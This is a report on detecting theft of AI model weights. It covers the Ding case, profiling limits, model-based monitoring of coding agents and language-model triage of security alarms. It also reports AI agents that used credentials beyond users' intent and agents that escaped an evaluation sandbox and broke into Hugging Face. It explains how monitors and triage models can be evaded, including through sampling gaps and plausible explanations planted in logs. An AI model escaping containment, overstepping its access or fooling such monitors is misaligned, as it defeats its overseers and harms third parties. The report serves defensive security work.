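Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helps graphics chips run machine-learning jobs, so he had permission to read confidential material about its data centres. According to the superseding indictment, he uploaded more than 1,000 files to a personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. The US Department of Justice's earlier *Indictment* (2024) put the number at more than 500. The evidence at trial covered more than 2,000 pages, according to the department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Those pages described Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer.

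Ding copied text from the source files into the Apple Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. A Google security manager testified that cutting and pasting had removed the information identifying Google as the author (Eslinger, 2026, *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told*). Google used data loss prevention software to monitor certain transfers, logged uploads to services such as Google Drive, and restricted the documents to staff whose jobs involved them, including Ding.

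Assuming the files averaged one megabyte, the uploads were tiny, at about 3 megabytes a day over the year. With their ranking, Marchetti and colleagues struggled to pick out some machines that leaked 500 megabytes a day. The destination probably didn't stand out either, since Google's staff have many reasons to connect to Google's own cloud.

The indictment gives this sequence of events:

| Date | What Ding did | What Google knew or did |
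|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to May 2023 | Uploaded more than 1,000 files | Kept a record of his network activity but didn't notice the uploads |
| From June 2022 | Received an offer to become technology chief of a Chinese start-up | Didn't know |
| 24 November 2023 | Pitched his own company to investors in Beijing | Didn't know |
| 2 December | Uploaded more files, from China, to a second personal account | Detected this upload by 8 December |
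| 4, 6 and 8 December | Had a colleague scan his badge at the office while he was in China | Found out later from camera footage |
| 8 December | Told an investigator the files were evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted all copies | Left his network access in place |
| 26 December | Resigned by email | |
| About 29 December | | Learned of the investor pitch, suspended his access, searched his past activity and found the earlier uploads |

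Google discovered the main theft 19 months after it began and almost eight months after it ended. Its monitoring caught the upload of 2 December, but Google discovered the older uploads after news of a presentation in Beijing. The records needed to find them already existed. Prosecutors also showed that Ding downloaded the stolen documents to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, so he did this after signing the statement that he had deleted everything.

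The badge scans placed Ding in California while he was in China, which should have made Google's location alert more likely to go off. The indictment doesn't mention such an alert. Other signs were outside Google's systems. Law360's *USA v. Ding* reports an FBI agent's testimony that Ding had used a fake email account to impersonate a Google vice-president whom he had listed as a business reference.

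A sequence model might have flagged the movement of text from a confidential document to a notes application, then to a PDF and a personal account. But it would have needed detailed logs from the laptop, and many employees probably save notes in a similar way. The Wire China reported that Ding's lawyers argued the notes were personal and meant to help him remember his work, and that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had passed the alleged secrets to anyone.

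A jury convicted Ding on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In June the judge refused to overturn the theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and his company, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) explains that the evidence didn't show he knew or intended that China's government would benefit. He received a prison sentence of one year minus a day on 1 September, as reported by Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, and has appealed. (An engineer who stole missile-detection technology from a Californian company received 46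 months, according to the US Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*.)

Ding's method of pasting data into a notes application wouldn't work for terabytes of weights. But like Ding, a thief with legitimate access to the weights could get past access controls. A company might also make the same mistake of investigating one upload without searching the employee's earlier activity.

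### An allegation at xAI

In August 2025 the AI developer xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him or her of copying confidential files from a company laptop to a personal system shortly before resigning to join OpenAI. xAI alleged that the engineer renamed and compressed the files and deleted browsing history and logs. The company said it discovered the copying after the resignation, during a routine review of security logs.

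If xAI's account is right, its logs were more effective than Google's had been, though they still revealed the copying too late to stop it. Checking the recent activity of people who resign is a sensible precaution and may be enough to catch someone who copies everything in their last week. It would have worked badly on Ding, because a search of the 90 days before his resignation would have found the December upload but missed the thousand or so earlier files.

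### Why AI researchers are hard to profile

Large transfers and new tools are normal for AI researchers, which makes a research enclave hard to monitor. Researchers also change projects often, so a profile of someone's normal behaviour may be useless within two months.

Peer comparison works poorly because the groups are so small. If a detector includes a person in the team's average and standard deviation, that person can never be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the average in a team of n people. The maximum is about 1.8 in a team of five, and an alarm set at 3 could never go off in a team of fewer than 11. Leaving the person out of the calculation removes this limit, but in a team of five, a standard deviation estimated from the other four people is typically wrong by about 40 per cent, even if their behaviour follows a bell curve.

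A larger peer group gives a steadier estimate of normal behaviour, but it mixes people who do different jobs. If five people who compress models were grouped with 200 other researchers, all five would look suspicious, because compressing weights is their job and also what a thief would do. A developer could instead compare each person's activity with the task they are doing. If a researcher has asked for one checkpoint to run an evaluation, reading twenty is odd even if nobody else has done that job.

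### AI agents on staff credentials

AI agents make profiles of staff less reliable. An agent that writes and runs code for an employee often acts with the employee's permissions, and a simple log may record its actions under the employee's name. Agents can work all night and run several jobs at once, so the hour and pace of activity are weaker evidence of who is using the account.

In a hypothetical example, a researcher types an average of 300 commands a day, with a standard deviation of 100. Once the researcher starts using agents, the account averages 6,000 commands a day, with a standard deviation of 2,000. A detector trained on the old activity would now raise an alarm every day. After the detector is retrained on the new activity, an intruder who adds 400 commands in a day raises the total by only a fifth of a standard deviation, compared with four standard deviations before the researcher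 used agents.

Giving each agent its own identity would separate the two profiles. The log could then record who started the agent and for what task, and the agent could have fewer permissions than the employee. Such arrangements were unsettled at Anthropic, according to its February report. Some of its autonomous coding agents ran in isolated environments, but others did not. Staff occasionally ran small prototypes from their own development environments without further supervision, usually with restricted permissions.

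Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, usually asked employees for approval before running a command that wasn't on their approved list. Anthropic found that this review seemed weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task, probably because almost everything employees reviewed was harmless. Most users also let the tool make code changes and run simple commands without asking.

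Anthropic therefore had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, supervise the agents. For more than 90 per cent of employees, it checked at least 10 per cent of code edits and commands. Each check also covered everything the agent had done earlier in the session, so a later check could catch a harmful command that had not been checked when it ran. If the checks fall at random on a tenth of actions, a harmful command followed by 20 others has an 89 per cent chance of being reviewed, but one at the very end of a session has only a 10 per cent chance. The monitoring was "offline", so it could identify a theft afterwards but wasn't designed to block the command.

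In tests, the supervisor caught 91 per cent of 187 synthetic examples of subtle attacks, between 98 and 100 per cent of two smaller sets, and all five real sessions that researchers had edited to include an attack. In live use it flagged about 10,000 items a week. Other models filtered and summarised these, and a researcher read about 20 transcripts. Neither the supervisor nor the staff found an action that would have contributed significantly to the kinds of sabotage that worried Anthropic, so nearly all the flagged items were presumably false alarms or minor problems. Anthropic didn't publish a false alarm rate, and the tests concerned sabotage in general rather than weight theft.

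Agents are easier to monitor than people in one respect. An agent's transcript normally includes its instructions, so a supervisor can compare what the agent did with what the employee asked for, whereas UEBA has to infer an employee's purpose from actions alone. This comparison could reveal that an agent had gone beyond its task. Anthropic says Opus 4.6 did so in very rare cases, for instance by using credentials in ways the user hadn't intended. The comparison helps less when a malicious employee gives the agent a plausible reason for copying the weights.

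### Two-person authorisation and fewer people with access

Two-person authorisation means that nobody can open the weights without a second employee's approval. Unlike UEBA, it acts before the copying starts and needs no baseline. Reducing the number of people with access also helps. If 300 employees can read the weights and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying to steal them in a given year, the chance of an attempt is about 3 per cent a year. With 30 employees, it falls to 0.3 per cent. If a second person also refuses four out of five improper requests, the chance of an attempt that gets past approval is 0.06 per cent.

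Fewer people also means fewer false alarms, just as fewer machines did in the weight enclave example. Peer comparison would work less well with so few people, but a reviewer could check most of what they did with the weights.

The weak point is the second person, who may approve a request without checking it. Ding's colleague agreed to scan his badge while he was away, and Anthropic's staff approved agents' commands without much thought. Approving a trusted teammate's access requests could easily become a similar habit. A developer could test for this by occasionally sending improper requests and counting how many are approved. The approver could also come from another team, though someone outside the project may not know whether a request makes sense.

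An employee approved to open the weights for a good reason can still copy them. Addressing that risk takes UEBA or an interface that never hands over the file. Anthropic requires a second approval and has automated anomaly detection, yet its February programme still excluded sophisticated insiders, so by its own judgement the two measures together didn't protect it against them.

Restricting access would be a better investment than behaviour analytics for a developer who had to choose, because it doesn't depend on recognising a thief's behaviour. Behaviour analytics is most useful for monitoring the few people and programs that must keep their access, and for detecting when someone approves every request within seconds.

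### Objections to monitoring staff

UEBA can reveal private information about people who have done nothing wrong, such as their health, their plans to change jobs, or their contacts with a journalist or regulator. An AI company's employees may need to report safety problems outside the company, and their employer could use a tool meant for catching thieves to identify them. Restricting the software to detecting theft would not rule this out, because employees who report safety problems may also copy internal documents.

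A better reply is to limit what the company collects. It can monitor the systems that hold weights closely and leave personal messages alone. It can also hide names until a score passes a threshold and two people from different departments agree to reveal them. Hiding names offers little protection in a team of five, though. Narrow monitoring can also miss theft, and a system that monitored only the weight store would have missed everything Ding did.

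Another objection is that profiling falls unfairly on foreign staff. If a detector adds points for trips to China, it will flag many employees who are visiting their parents. If 200 employees at a hypothetical company visited China each year and one of them stole something once a decade, only 1 in 2,000 visits would be linked to a theft. Google's practice of limiting network access for anyone travelling to certain countries is easier to defend, because it applies to every traveller and doesn't treat the trip as evidence against them. It may still burden some groups more than others.

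Monitoring may also damage trust. Researchers who feel suspected may hide mistakes or move to a competitor, and resentment could give someone a motive to steal. But good logs can also protect honest employees by showing that an intruder was using their login. Two-person authorisation may cause less resentment because it applies to everyone, including executives, and doesn't involve a secret score.

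Privacy protections reduce monitoring coverage. A fairly small minority of Anthropic's employees opted out of having their coding agents monitored, some because they worked with customer data and the monitor couldn't yet provide the privacy that data required. An intruder who knew which accounts were exempt would have good reason to steal one of them.

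## Who reads the alarms: analysts and AI triage

Every detector described so far relies on somebody to read its alarms. At a large company this is usually the job of a security operations centre (SOC), a team that monitors the company's networks and machines. In some SOCs a language model now reads the alarms first.

### From an alarm to a finding

Monitoring software gathers alarms from a company's tools into one queue. An analyst picks an alarm and looks for context, such as who owns the machine, what it normally does, what else happened at the time and whether anyone had planned a change. If the analyst judges that there is an innocent explanation, they close the alarm, and nobody may look at it again. Otherwise they escalate it to more experienced colleagues, who try to confirm or rule out an intrusion.

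Escalating an alarm doesn't guarantee a response. When criminals broke into the retailer Target in 2013, a newly installed detector flagged their malware. Target's SOC in Bangalore escalated the alarm to its SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action, as Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic recount in *99% False Positives* (2022).

### False alarms and benign triggers

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven security operations centers. Their paper's title comes from one lead analyst's estimate: "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". One survey respondent reported finding one real threat in every 100 alarms investigated, and another reported 50 in 200. The researchers recruited through their own contacts, mostly at British security firms, so the answers may not be typical.

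The interviewees distinguished two kinds of false positive. A false alarm goes off when nothing relevant to security has happened. A benign trigger is a correct detection of activity with a legitimate reason. For example, one SOC spent time investigating a large outgoing connection from its client to another company before learning that the client had just bought that company. The interviewees attributed most false positives to benign triggers.

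Some alarms come from benign triggers, which are unusual but harmless events. The calculations in earlier sections include these alarms among the false ones, but a better model of normal traffic does little to prevent them. For example, when an AI developer first copies its weights to a new data centre, only someone who knows about the plan can tell that the transfer is harmless.

### How many alarms analysts face

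The best independent measurement comes from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, analysed 115 million network alarms that the centre's SOC received between 2018 and 2022. The team of nine received between 24,000 and 134,000 alarms a day. Even at the lower figure, each member would have had to read one every 11 seconds over an eight-hour day, although software handled some automatically from 2020.

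About 49 per cent of the alarms were benign triggers, and at least 27 per cent came from attacks that failed. Only 0.01 per cent were connected with successful attacks. There were 11 successful attacks in the period, and the network alarms could not have revealed four of them. The centre runs an open research network that attracts attacks from all over the world, so a weight enclave should produce far fewer alarms.

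Company surveys report fewer alarms, but still more than people can read. According to TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026), the average organisation in a Ponemon Institute survey had 4,330 alarms a day, and its seven people investigated 37 per cent of them. That left about two minutes per investigated alarm. A seller of AI security software commissioned the survey, so it had an interest in the result.

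Analysts also make mistakes on the alarms they do read. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms*, showed 12 SOC employees real alarms from their own workplace. The employees judged 83 per cent correctly but rarely gave a correct reason. Attacks are also harder to recognise when they are rare. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) cites laboratory work in which people became worse at recognising malicious emails as the share of such emails fell.

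### AI triage as a second test

In AI triage, a model reads each alarm and either closes it or passes it to a person. This is a second test, applied only to events the detector has flagged.

In the earlier example of 10,000 machines, the detector raised 135 true alarms and 36,500 false ones in a year, a precision of 0.37 per cent. Suppose a triage model passes 95 per cent of the true alarms and 2 per cent of the false ones to the analysts (both rates are invented). The odds that an alarm is real are then 47.5 times higher (0.95/0.02) if the model has passed it on. Precision rises to about 15 per cent, and the analysts get two false alarms a day instead of 100.

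The improvement is smaller if the triage model relies on the same evidence as the detector. Suppose a tenth of the false alarms come from legitimate transfers that nobody recorded. With only the detector's traffic logs, the model can't identify these transfers as legitimate, so it passes all those alarms on to the analysts.

| | Detector alone | With a triage model | With a triage model that can't explain a tenth of false alarms |
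|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms in the year | 135 | 128 | 128 |
| False alarms in the year | 36,500 | 730 | 4,307 |
| False alarms per day | 100 | 2 | 12 |
| Precision | 0.37% | 15% | 2.9% |

Shared mistakes about real thefts do more harm. A single theft caused all 135 true alarms, so if it looks like a routine backup, the model could dismiss every alarm for the same reason. A model that dismisses every alarm from one theft in 20 also passes on 95 per cent of true alarms on average, but the analysts never hear about that theft. To avoid this, the model needs evidence the detector doesn't have, such as another team's list of planned transfers.

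### Tests of language models

Three studies report both kinds of error. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, 2026) gave alarms from a four-day recording of an attack scenario to GPT-4.1 and let it search the surrounding logs. Canale (*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, 2026) simulated a large cloud provider and included the theft of model weights among the attacks. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) used alarms from two laboratory datasets, one of them the flawed CICIDS2017.

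| Test | Real attacks wrongly closed | False alarms correctly closed |
|---|---|---|
| Tsegai and colleagues, GPT-4.1 in a single pass | 91 of 225 alarms | 1,021 of 1,022 |
| Tsegai and colleagues, GPT-4.1 with a separate challenger | 7 of 225 alarms | 1,010 of 1,022 |
| Canale, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 17 of 39 attacks | About 92% |
| Canale, Gemini 4 | 12 of 39 attacks | About 90% |
| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 50 alarms | 46 of 50 |
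| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, GPT-5 on CICIDS2017 | 1 of 5 alarms | 30 of 30 |

In Canale's tests, the models were good at clearing the queue of alarms. Each alarm took them between 1 and 6 seconds and cost less than a cent. But in most of the tests, they also closed a worrying share of the alarms caused by real attacks.

Tsegai and colleagues found from the investigation records that one reason was that GPT-4.1 often treated an empty search as a sign that the activity was harmless. In a version that chose each search after reading the previous result, it closed 98.6 per cent of attack alarms when its searches found nothing, compared with 30.3 per cent when they found at least one record. This would be dangerous at a developer that had never turned on the data log for its checkpoint store, because every search for file reads would come back empty.

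Asking the model to review its own decisions made the results worse. One form of self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong. A design with three agents did much better. One agent commits to a decision, another challenges it without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a third makes the final decision. The third agent needs stronger evidence to close an alarm than to keep it open, because wrongly closing one is treated as the more serious error.

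In the same experiment, the researchers tried five simpler designs, all using GPT-4.1, and all five missed the same 26 attack alarms. If the designs' errors had been independent, all five would have missed only about nine of the same alarms. Running the same model several times is therefore a weak substitute for new evidence.

The best design's score looks close to that of the invented triage model above, but the test was easy in one respect, because two detection rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alarms and no benign ones. Escalating every alarm from those two rules would have caught 97.8 per cent of the attack alarms without escalating any benign ones, slightly more than the 96.9 per cent the agents caught. None of the attack alarms concerned exfiltration.

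Results from real companies are scarcer. *CORTEX* (2025), which draws on records of investigations in production environments, reports that several cooperating agents produce substantially fewer false positives than a single agent. Roelofs and colleagues (2024) combined alarms with a second layer of machine learning at a company with more than 50,000 employees, and found all 592 known attacks with only two false positives. A company that has never recorded a theft of its weights has far less to learn from.

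### Limiting what the model may close

Canale got better results by setting in advance which alarms the model could close. Rare, severe signals and high-risk alarms went straight to analysts, and the model could close others only if it stated a confidence of at least 0.9. In three simulations, the earlier stages detected 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those reached analysts whatever the model decided. Gemini 4 sent the other 25 to analysts too, and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new simulations, it failed to pass on four attacks.

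Better alarms helped more than the limits on the model did. In one simulation, analysts received 37 per cent of the attacks when Gemini 4 read alarms from a simple detection stage and 67 per cent when the alarms came from a better one, with the same number of false alarms. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) repeats a related criticism, that applying machine learning to large numbers of poor alarms is an "end of pipe" solution.

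Triage also can't catch an attack that no detector flagged. Canale's whole system found 88 per cent of the attacks whose types its rules were designed around, but only 17 per cent of other attacks. In real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's systems found the activity of the laboratory's own testers only once while staying within the limit on false alarms.

A developer could apply the same kind of policy to its weights. The weight enclave in the earlier example produced two false alarms a day, few enough for a person to read every one. The model could gather context on the enclave's alarms but would not be allowed to close them. It could still close routine alarms from the rest of the network.

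### What AI developers say about their own use

*How Anthropic's cybersecurity team built a threat detection platform with Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes CLUE, a system in which Claude reads every alarm before an analyst does. Claude searches staff messages, internal documents, code and data stores for context, then gives the alarm a label and a confidence score. For example, a conversation about planned maintenance can explain a benign alarm.

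Anthropic reports that its false-positive rate has fallen from about one alarm in three to 7 per cent. The other 93 per cent aren't necessarily attacks, because CLUE has a separate label for expected behaviour. Anthropic estimates that in 30 days CLUE did work that would have taken people 1,870 hours. Some of that was probably extra work rather than time saved, since staff had previously left weaker signals unexamined. The company compares CLUE's labels with its analysts' judgements, but it has published no miss rate and says it is still working out how to measure what each of them misses.

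OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, writes in *The Defender's Window* that AI triages "almost all" of the company's initial security alarms before people get involved, and that people remain responsible for the highest-impact decisions. He advises other organisations to start by having a model review alarms that analysts have already resolved, and only later to let it close narrowly defined false positives by itself. The advice is sensible, but the statement includes no measurements, so outsiders can't use it to judge how well OpenAI's own triage works.

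Use of such tools has spread faster than procedures for checking them. The security training organisation SANS (2026) surveyed 444 practitioners and managers and found that 79 per cent of SOCs used AI or machine learning, but only 36 per cent had made it part of a defined workflow. In the earlier survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, two of 20 people reported using machine-learning tools.

### Missed attacks, convincing explanations and hostile logs

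True alarms that a model wrongly closes are much harder to count than false ones it passes on, because analysts read only the alarms it passes on. In the example of 10,000 machines, the model would close about seven true alarms and 35,770 false ones in the year. If analysts rechecked a random 1 per cent of these closed alarms, they would read 358 and have only about a 7 per cent chance of finding a true one.

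Tests on past alarms have a similar weakness. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Ghifiardi, 2026) compared three triage methods on 74,909 production alarms that analysts had labelled. A set of that size is good for measuring unnecessary escalations. But if analysts had wrongly dismissed an attack, it would be labelled benign, and a method that also dismissed it would be scored as correct. Other tests are too small to show how often a method misses attacks. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports perfect scores on six alarms, apparently including four attacks. Catching four out of four is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with missing about half of all attacks.

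Staged thefts are the most practical way to measure misses. Testers should add the resulting alarms to the live queue without labeling them as tests, and count each theft once, however many alarms it raises.

A model's clear explanation does little to show whether its decision is right. In Canale's main tests, the models never cited an event that wasn't in the evidence, yet they still closed real attacks. Small models that Canale had trained for triage stated a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, so their confidence couldn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. An analyst who reads a fluent account of why a transfer is harmless may also stop looking for other explanations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS* quotes SANS's warning that analysts often adopt AI tools individually, with no organisational structure for validating them.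 A developer could limit these risks by requiring the model to link each closure to a record that an analyst can check, such as an approved transfer request.

Attackers can also influence what the model reads, because logs contain text from users and programs. Canale found that instructions hidden in such text rarely changed a verdict, but that plausible innocent explanations often did, particularly with the smaller model and an attacker who could keep trying. Telling the model to distrust the text didn't solve the problem. The best protection was evidence that the attacker couldn't edit. In tests of Canale's complete system on seven attacks, the attacker sometimes got Gemini 4 to close an alarm, but each attack had also raised another alarm that the attacker couldn't influence.

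## Dwell time and the race between detection and completed theft

Even a correct alarm comes too late if the thief has already finished copying the weights. Security firms describe this race with several intervals. Dwell time runs from an intruder's entry until the defender discovers the intrusion. Time to exfiltration runs from entry until stolen data start to leave. Time to detect runs from entry to the first true alarm, and can be much shorter than the dwell time if nobody recognises what the alarm means. Time to contain runs from that alarm until the defender has cut the intruder off.

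A developer saves its weights only if the alarm and the cut-off both come before the last byte the thief needs has left. Let D be the time to detect, C the time to contain, E the time to exfiltration, S the amount of data the thief needs and r the copying speed. The developer wins if

D + C < E + S/r

Better detectors reduce D, and faster responses reduce C. Access controls increase E by making the weights harder to reach, and a bandwidth cap increases S/r.

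### How long the copying takes

The table gives S/r for a 1-terabyte file and for the same file after 16-fold compression. Real transfers are somewhat slower because no link sustains its full rated speed.

| Copying speed | 1 TB | 62.5 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 83 minutes |
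| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 14 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 6 days |

At the top speed, a security team would have to notice the copying, understand it and stop it within a quarter of an hour. At 10 megabits per second, a team that didn't respond until after a weekend could still prevent the full-size file from being completely copied, but not the compressed one.

### How long intruders stay hidden

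The best-known dwell-time statistics come from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time of 14 days for Mandiant's investigations of attacks during 2025, up from 11 days the year before. The median was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a hidden access tool that spies install on network equipment, lasted 393 days on average.

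| Mandiant's figure for 2025 | Dwell time | Daily amount that would copy 1 TB in that time |
|---|---|---|
| All intrusions, median | 14 days | 71 GB |
| Espionage, median | 122 days | 8.2 GB |
| BRICKSTORM intrusions, average | 393 days | 2.5 GB |

Daily traffic from the service account in the first worked example had a standard deviation of 10 gigabytes. A spy who went undetected for a typical 122 days could copy a terabyte from it by taking about 8 gigabytes a day, which is less than one standard deviation. A test that adds up small daily excesses could still catch the copying. Mandiant warns that companies commonly keep logs for 90 days, which is too short to show how a BRICKSTORM intruder got in.

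Spies can have a long dwell time and still copy data quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation that exported whole mailboxes in bulk and registered its own devices with victims' accounts to keep its access. A weight thief might similarly take the current model on the first day and then wait for the next one. The dwell time would be long, but the developer would have had less than a day to stop the first theft.

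Other intruders leave very little time. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) covers more than 750 incidents and puts the time from entry to exfiltration at 72 minutes in the fastest cases. *The Machine-Speed Mandate* (Sivesind, 2026) says that figure describes the fastest quarter of intrusions, which took 285 minutes a year earlier. It also reports that some simulated attacks using AI took only 25 minutes. Neither source gives a median, so we can't tell how quickly a typical intruder moved.

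If a thief began copying a 1-terabyte file 72 minutes after breaking in, the developer would have 85 minutes from the break-in to stop the theft if the link ran at 10 gigabits per second, but about 23 hours if it ran at 100 megabits per second. The speed of the link therefore affects the time available more than the speed of the break-in does, unless the link is very fast.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes a split between criminals who act as fast as they can and spies who try to stay as long as they can. Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in and pass their access to others. The median time between the break-in and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. An alarm about minor malware on a laptop may therefore be the only warning before a much more capable group arrives, so Kutscher advises treating such alarms as urgent.

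### Why these figures are probably too optimistic

Mandiant and Palo Alto Networks count only the intrusions their clients asked them to investigate. This leaves out companies that handled a small incident themselves and companies that never noticed an intrusion. Omitting the second group biases the published dwell time downwards. Suppose investigators know of 100 intrusions and another 50 went unnoticed. The median of all 150 is then the 75th percentile of the known ones, which could be several times the published median. If more than half of all intrusions go unnoticed, the median has no finite value.

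Ransomware also shortens dwell time, because the attackers have to announce themselves to get paid. In Mandiant's ransomware cases, victims learned of the breach from the attackers 44 per cent of the time. Across all its cases, victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 per cent, heard from outsiders in 34 per cent and heard from the attackers in 14 per cent. Somebody who steals weights to use them in secret won't notify the victim. Outsiders may not help much either, since they often learn of a breach when stolen data turn up for sale, and a stolen model could run for years in a private data centre.

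Some of the yearly change in dwell time also reflects which cases Mandiant received. The firm attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days largely to more espionage and North Korean cases, so the rise doesn't show that companies got worse at detection. In fact, the share of victims that found the evidence themselves rose from 43 to 52 per cent.

Both firms sell help with detection and response, which gives them a reason to emphasise speed. But Palo Alto Networks also reports, less flatteringly for the industry's products, that in many of its cases the evidence was already in the logs and staff lost time piecing it together from several disconnected systems. Many of the victims were running 50 or more security products.

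None of these figures measures the theft of model weights, and no firm appears to publish when the last stolen byte left. The figures are most useful as a warning against assuming that a company will notice an intruder within hours.

### Theft in minutes, weeks or years

Rinberg and colleagues distinguish three settings according to how much time a theft leaves for people to respond.

In fast exfiltration, the copying ends before anyone can intervene. For example, a thief who controls 10,000 servers could send a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For a 1-terabyte model, each server would send 100 megabytes, which takes 80 seconds at 10 megabits per second. Alerting an analyst would be too slow to stop this, and limiting each server's traffic separately wouldn't stop it either. The developer needs a cap on the combined traffic, rules that block the copying outright, or an automatic cut-off.

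Anomaly detection and a good security team can contribute most against exfiltration of intermediate speed, which takes days or weeks, because the team has time to investigate an alarm and the thief is still moving enough data each day to attract attention. Most of the benefit is lost if nobody works at weekends or if alarms wait in a queue.

Slow exfiltration takes months or years, and the stolen model may have lost its value by the time the thief has all of it. The useful controls against a theft this slow are tests that accumulate evidence, logs kept for longer than the theft would take, and regular replacement of the model.

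Rinberg and colleagues point out that any detection scheme makes a thief choose between stealing quickly at a high risk of discovery and stealing slowly enough to escape it. A bandwidth cap and their check on a model's replies can both slow a theft, but the extra time helps only if somebody uses it to look for the thief.

### Partial copies and old models

A theft may succeed before the whole file has been copied. The extra training that Brown and colleagues used to repair compressed models might also make up for missing weights, although they didn't test this. If a model still worked after repair with a tenth of its weights missing, stopping the copying at 95 per cent would be too late, even though the incident might be recorded as an interrupted theft. A developer should therefore aim to stop the copying early and treat a large partial loss as serious.

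Slow theft is harmless only if old weights lose their value, which they do for a competitor. Claude Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's best model in February 2026, but by April the company had Mythos Preview. A rival that took a year to copy Opus 4.6 would have a product few customers would pay much for.

What a model can do matters more to someone who wants to misuse it than its rank among other models. Anthropic's September report covers serious break-ins at governments and companies in which the attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the stronger Fable and Mythos classes. A stolen model could remain dangerous long after its developer had replaced it. The danger of the theft itself would fall mainly when anyone could download an equally capable open model, and the developer can't control how soon that happens.

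### Intrusions run by AI

AI shortens the time an intruder needs to reach the data. Anthropic's report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they went from first access to a software company to bulk theft within hours. They also took more than a terabyte from a technology provider, so criminals who use AI already move as much data as a large weight file contains, though Anthropic doesn't say how long that transfer took.

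People still chose the targets and decided what to do with the stolen data. AI agents did much of the work in between, sometimes against several victims at once. Anthropic notes that the attacks used familiar methods, and that a person directed every step in some of the most serious cases. The report covers only the most notable cases Anthropic found among attackers who used its own models, so it shows what attackers can do with AI but not what they typically do.

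Mandiant's assessment seems more sceptical, since Kutscher writes that 2025 was not the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. But both accounts can be right, because most of Anthropic's cases date from after the period Mandiant's data cover.

AI can't make a network link carry more data than its capacity. Suppose intruders used to need two weeks to reach the weights and AI cuts this to three hours. At 10 gigabits per second, the time the developer has to detect and stop the theft falls from two weeks to a little over three hours. At 10 megabits per second, it falls from 23 days to just over nine, because the transfer itself takes about nine days. As break-ins get faster, the transfer accounts for a larger share of the time the developer has left.

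### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI and Hugging Face have both published timelines of the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which is rare for the source and victim of an attack. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack in a supposedly closed environment. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test.

According to OpenAI, on 26 June agents first took over an internal server that supplied software packages. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. Responders correctly traced the activity to the evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents kept control of the server until it failed under the load they had created. OpenAI then investigated again, found the takeover and shut the server down on 5 July. It resumed the evaluations two days later, and on 8 July agents found a new way to reach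 the internet.

| Intrusion | Start | Detection | First containment | Time from start to containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package server | 26 June | Alarm on 27 June | 5 July | 9 days |
| OpenAI, after agents reached the internet | 8 July | Alarm on 19 July | 20 July | 12 days |
| Hugging Face's production systems | 11 July | By 13 July | 13 July | About 2 days |

In the first row, detection took only about one day. The delay came afterwards, when responders let the run continue because they had an explanation for the activity. Evaluations of hacking skills produce alarming logs even when they are legitimate. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

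The alarm on 19 July concerned unusual account activity inside OpenAI, and at first nobody there connected it with Hugging Face, which had announced a breach three days earlier. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face*, the two companies made the connection when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites people familiar with the investigation who said that OpenAI noticed its agents' activity only after the FBI knew of the attack.

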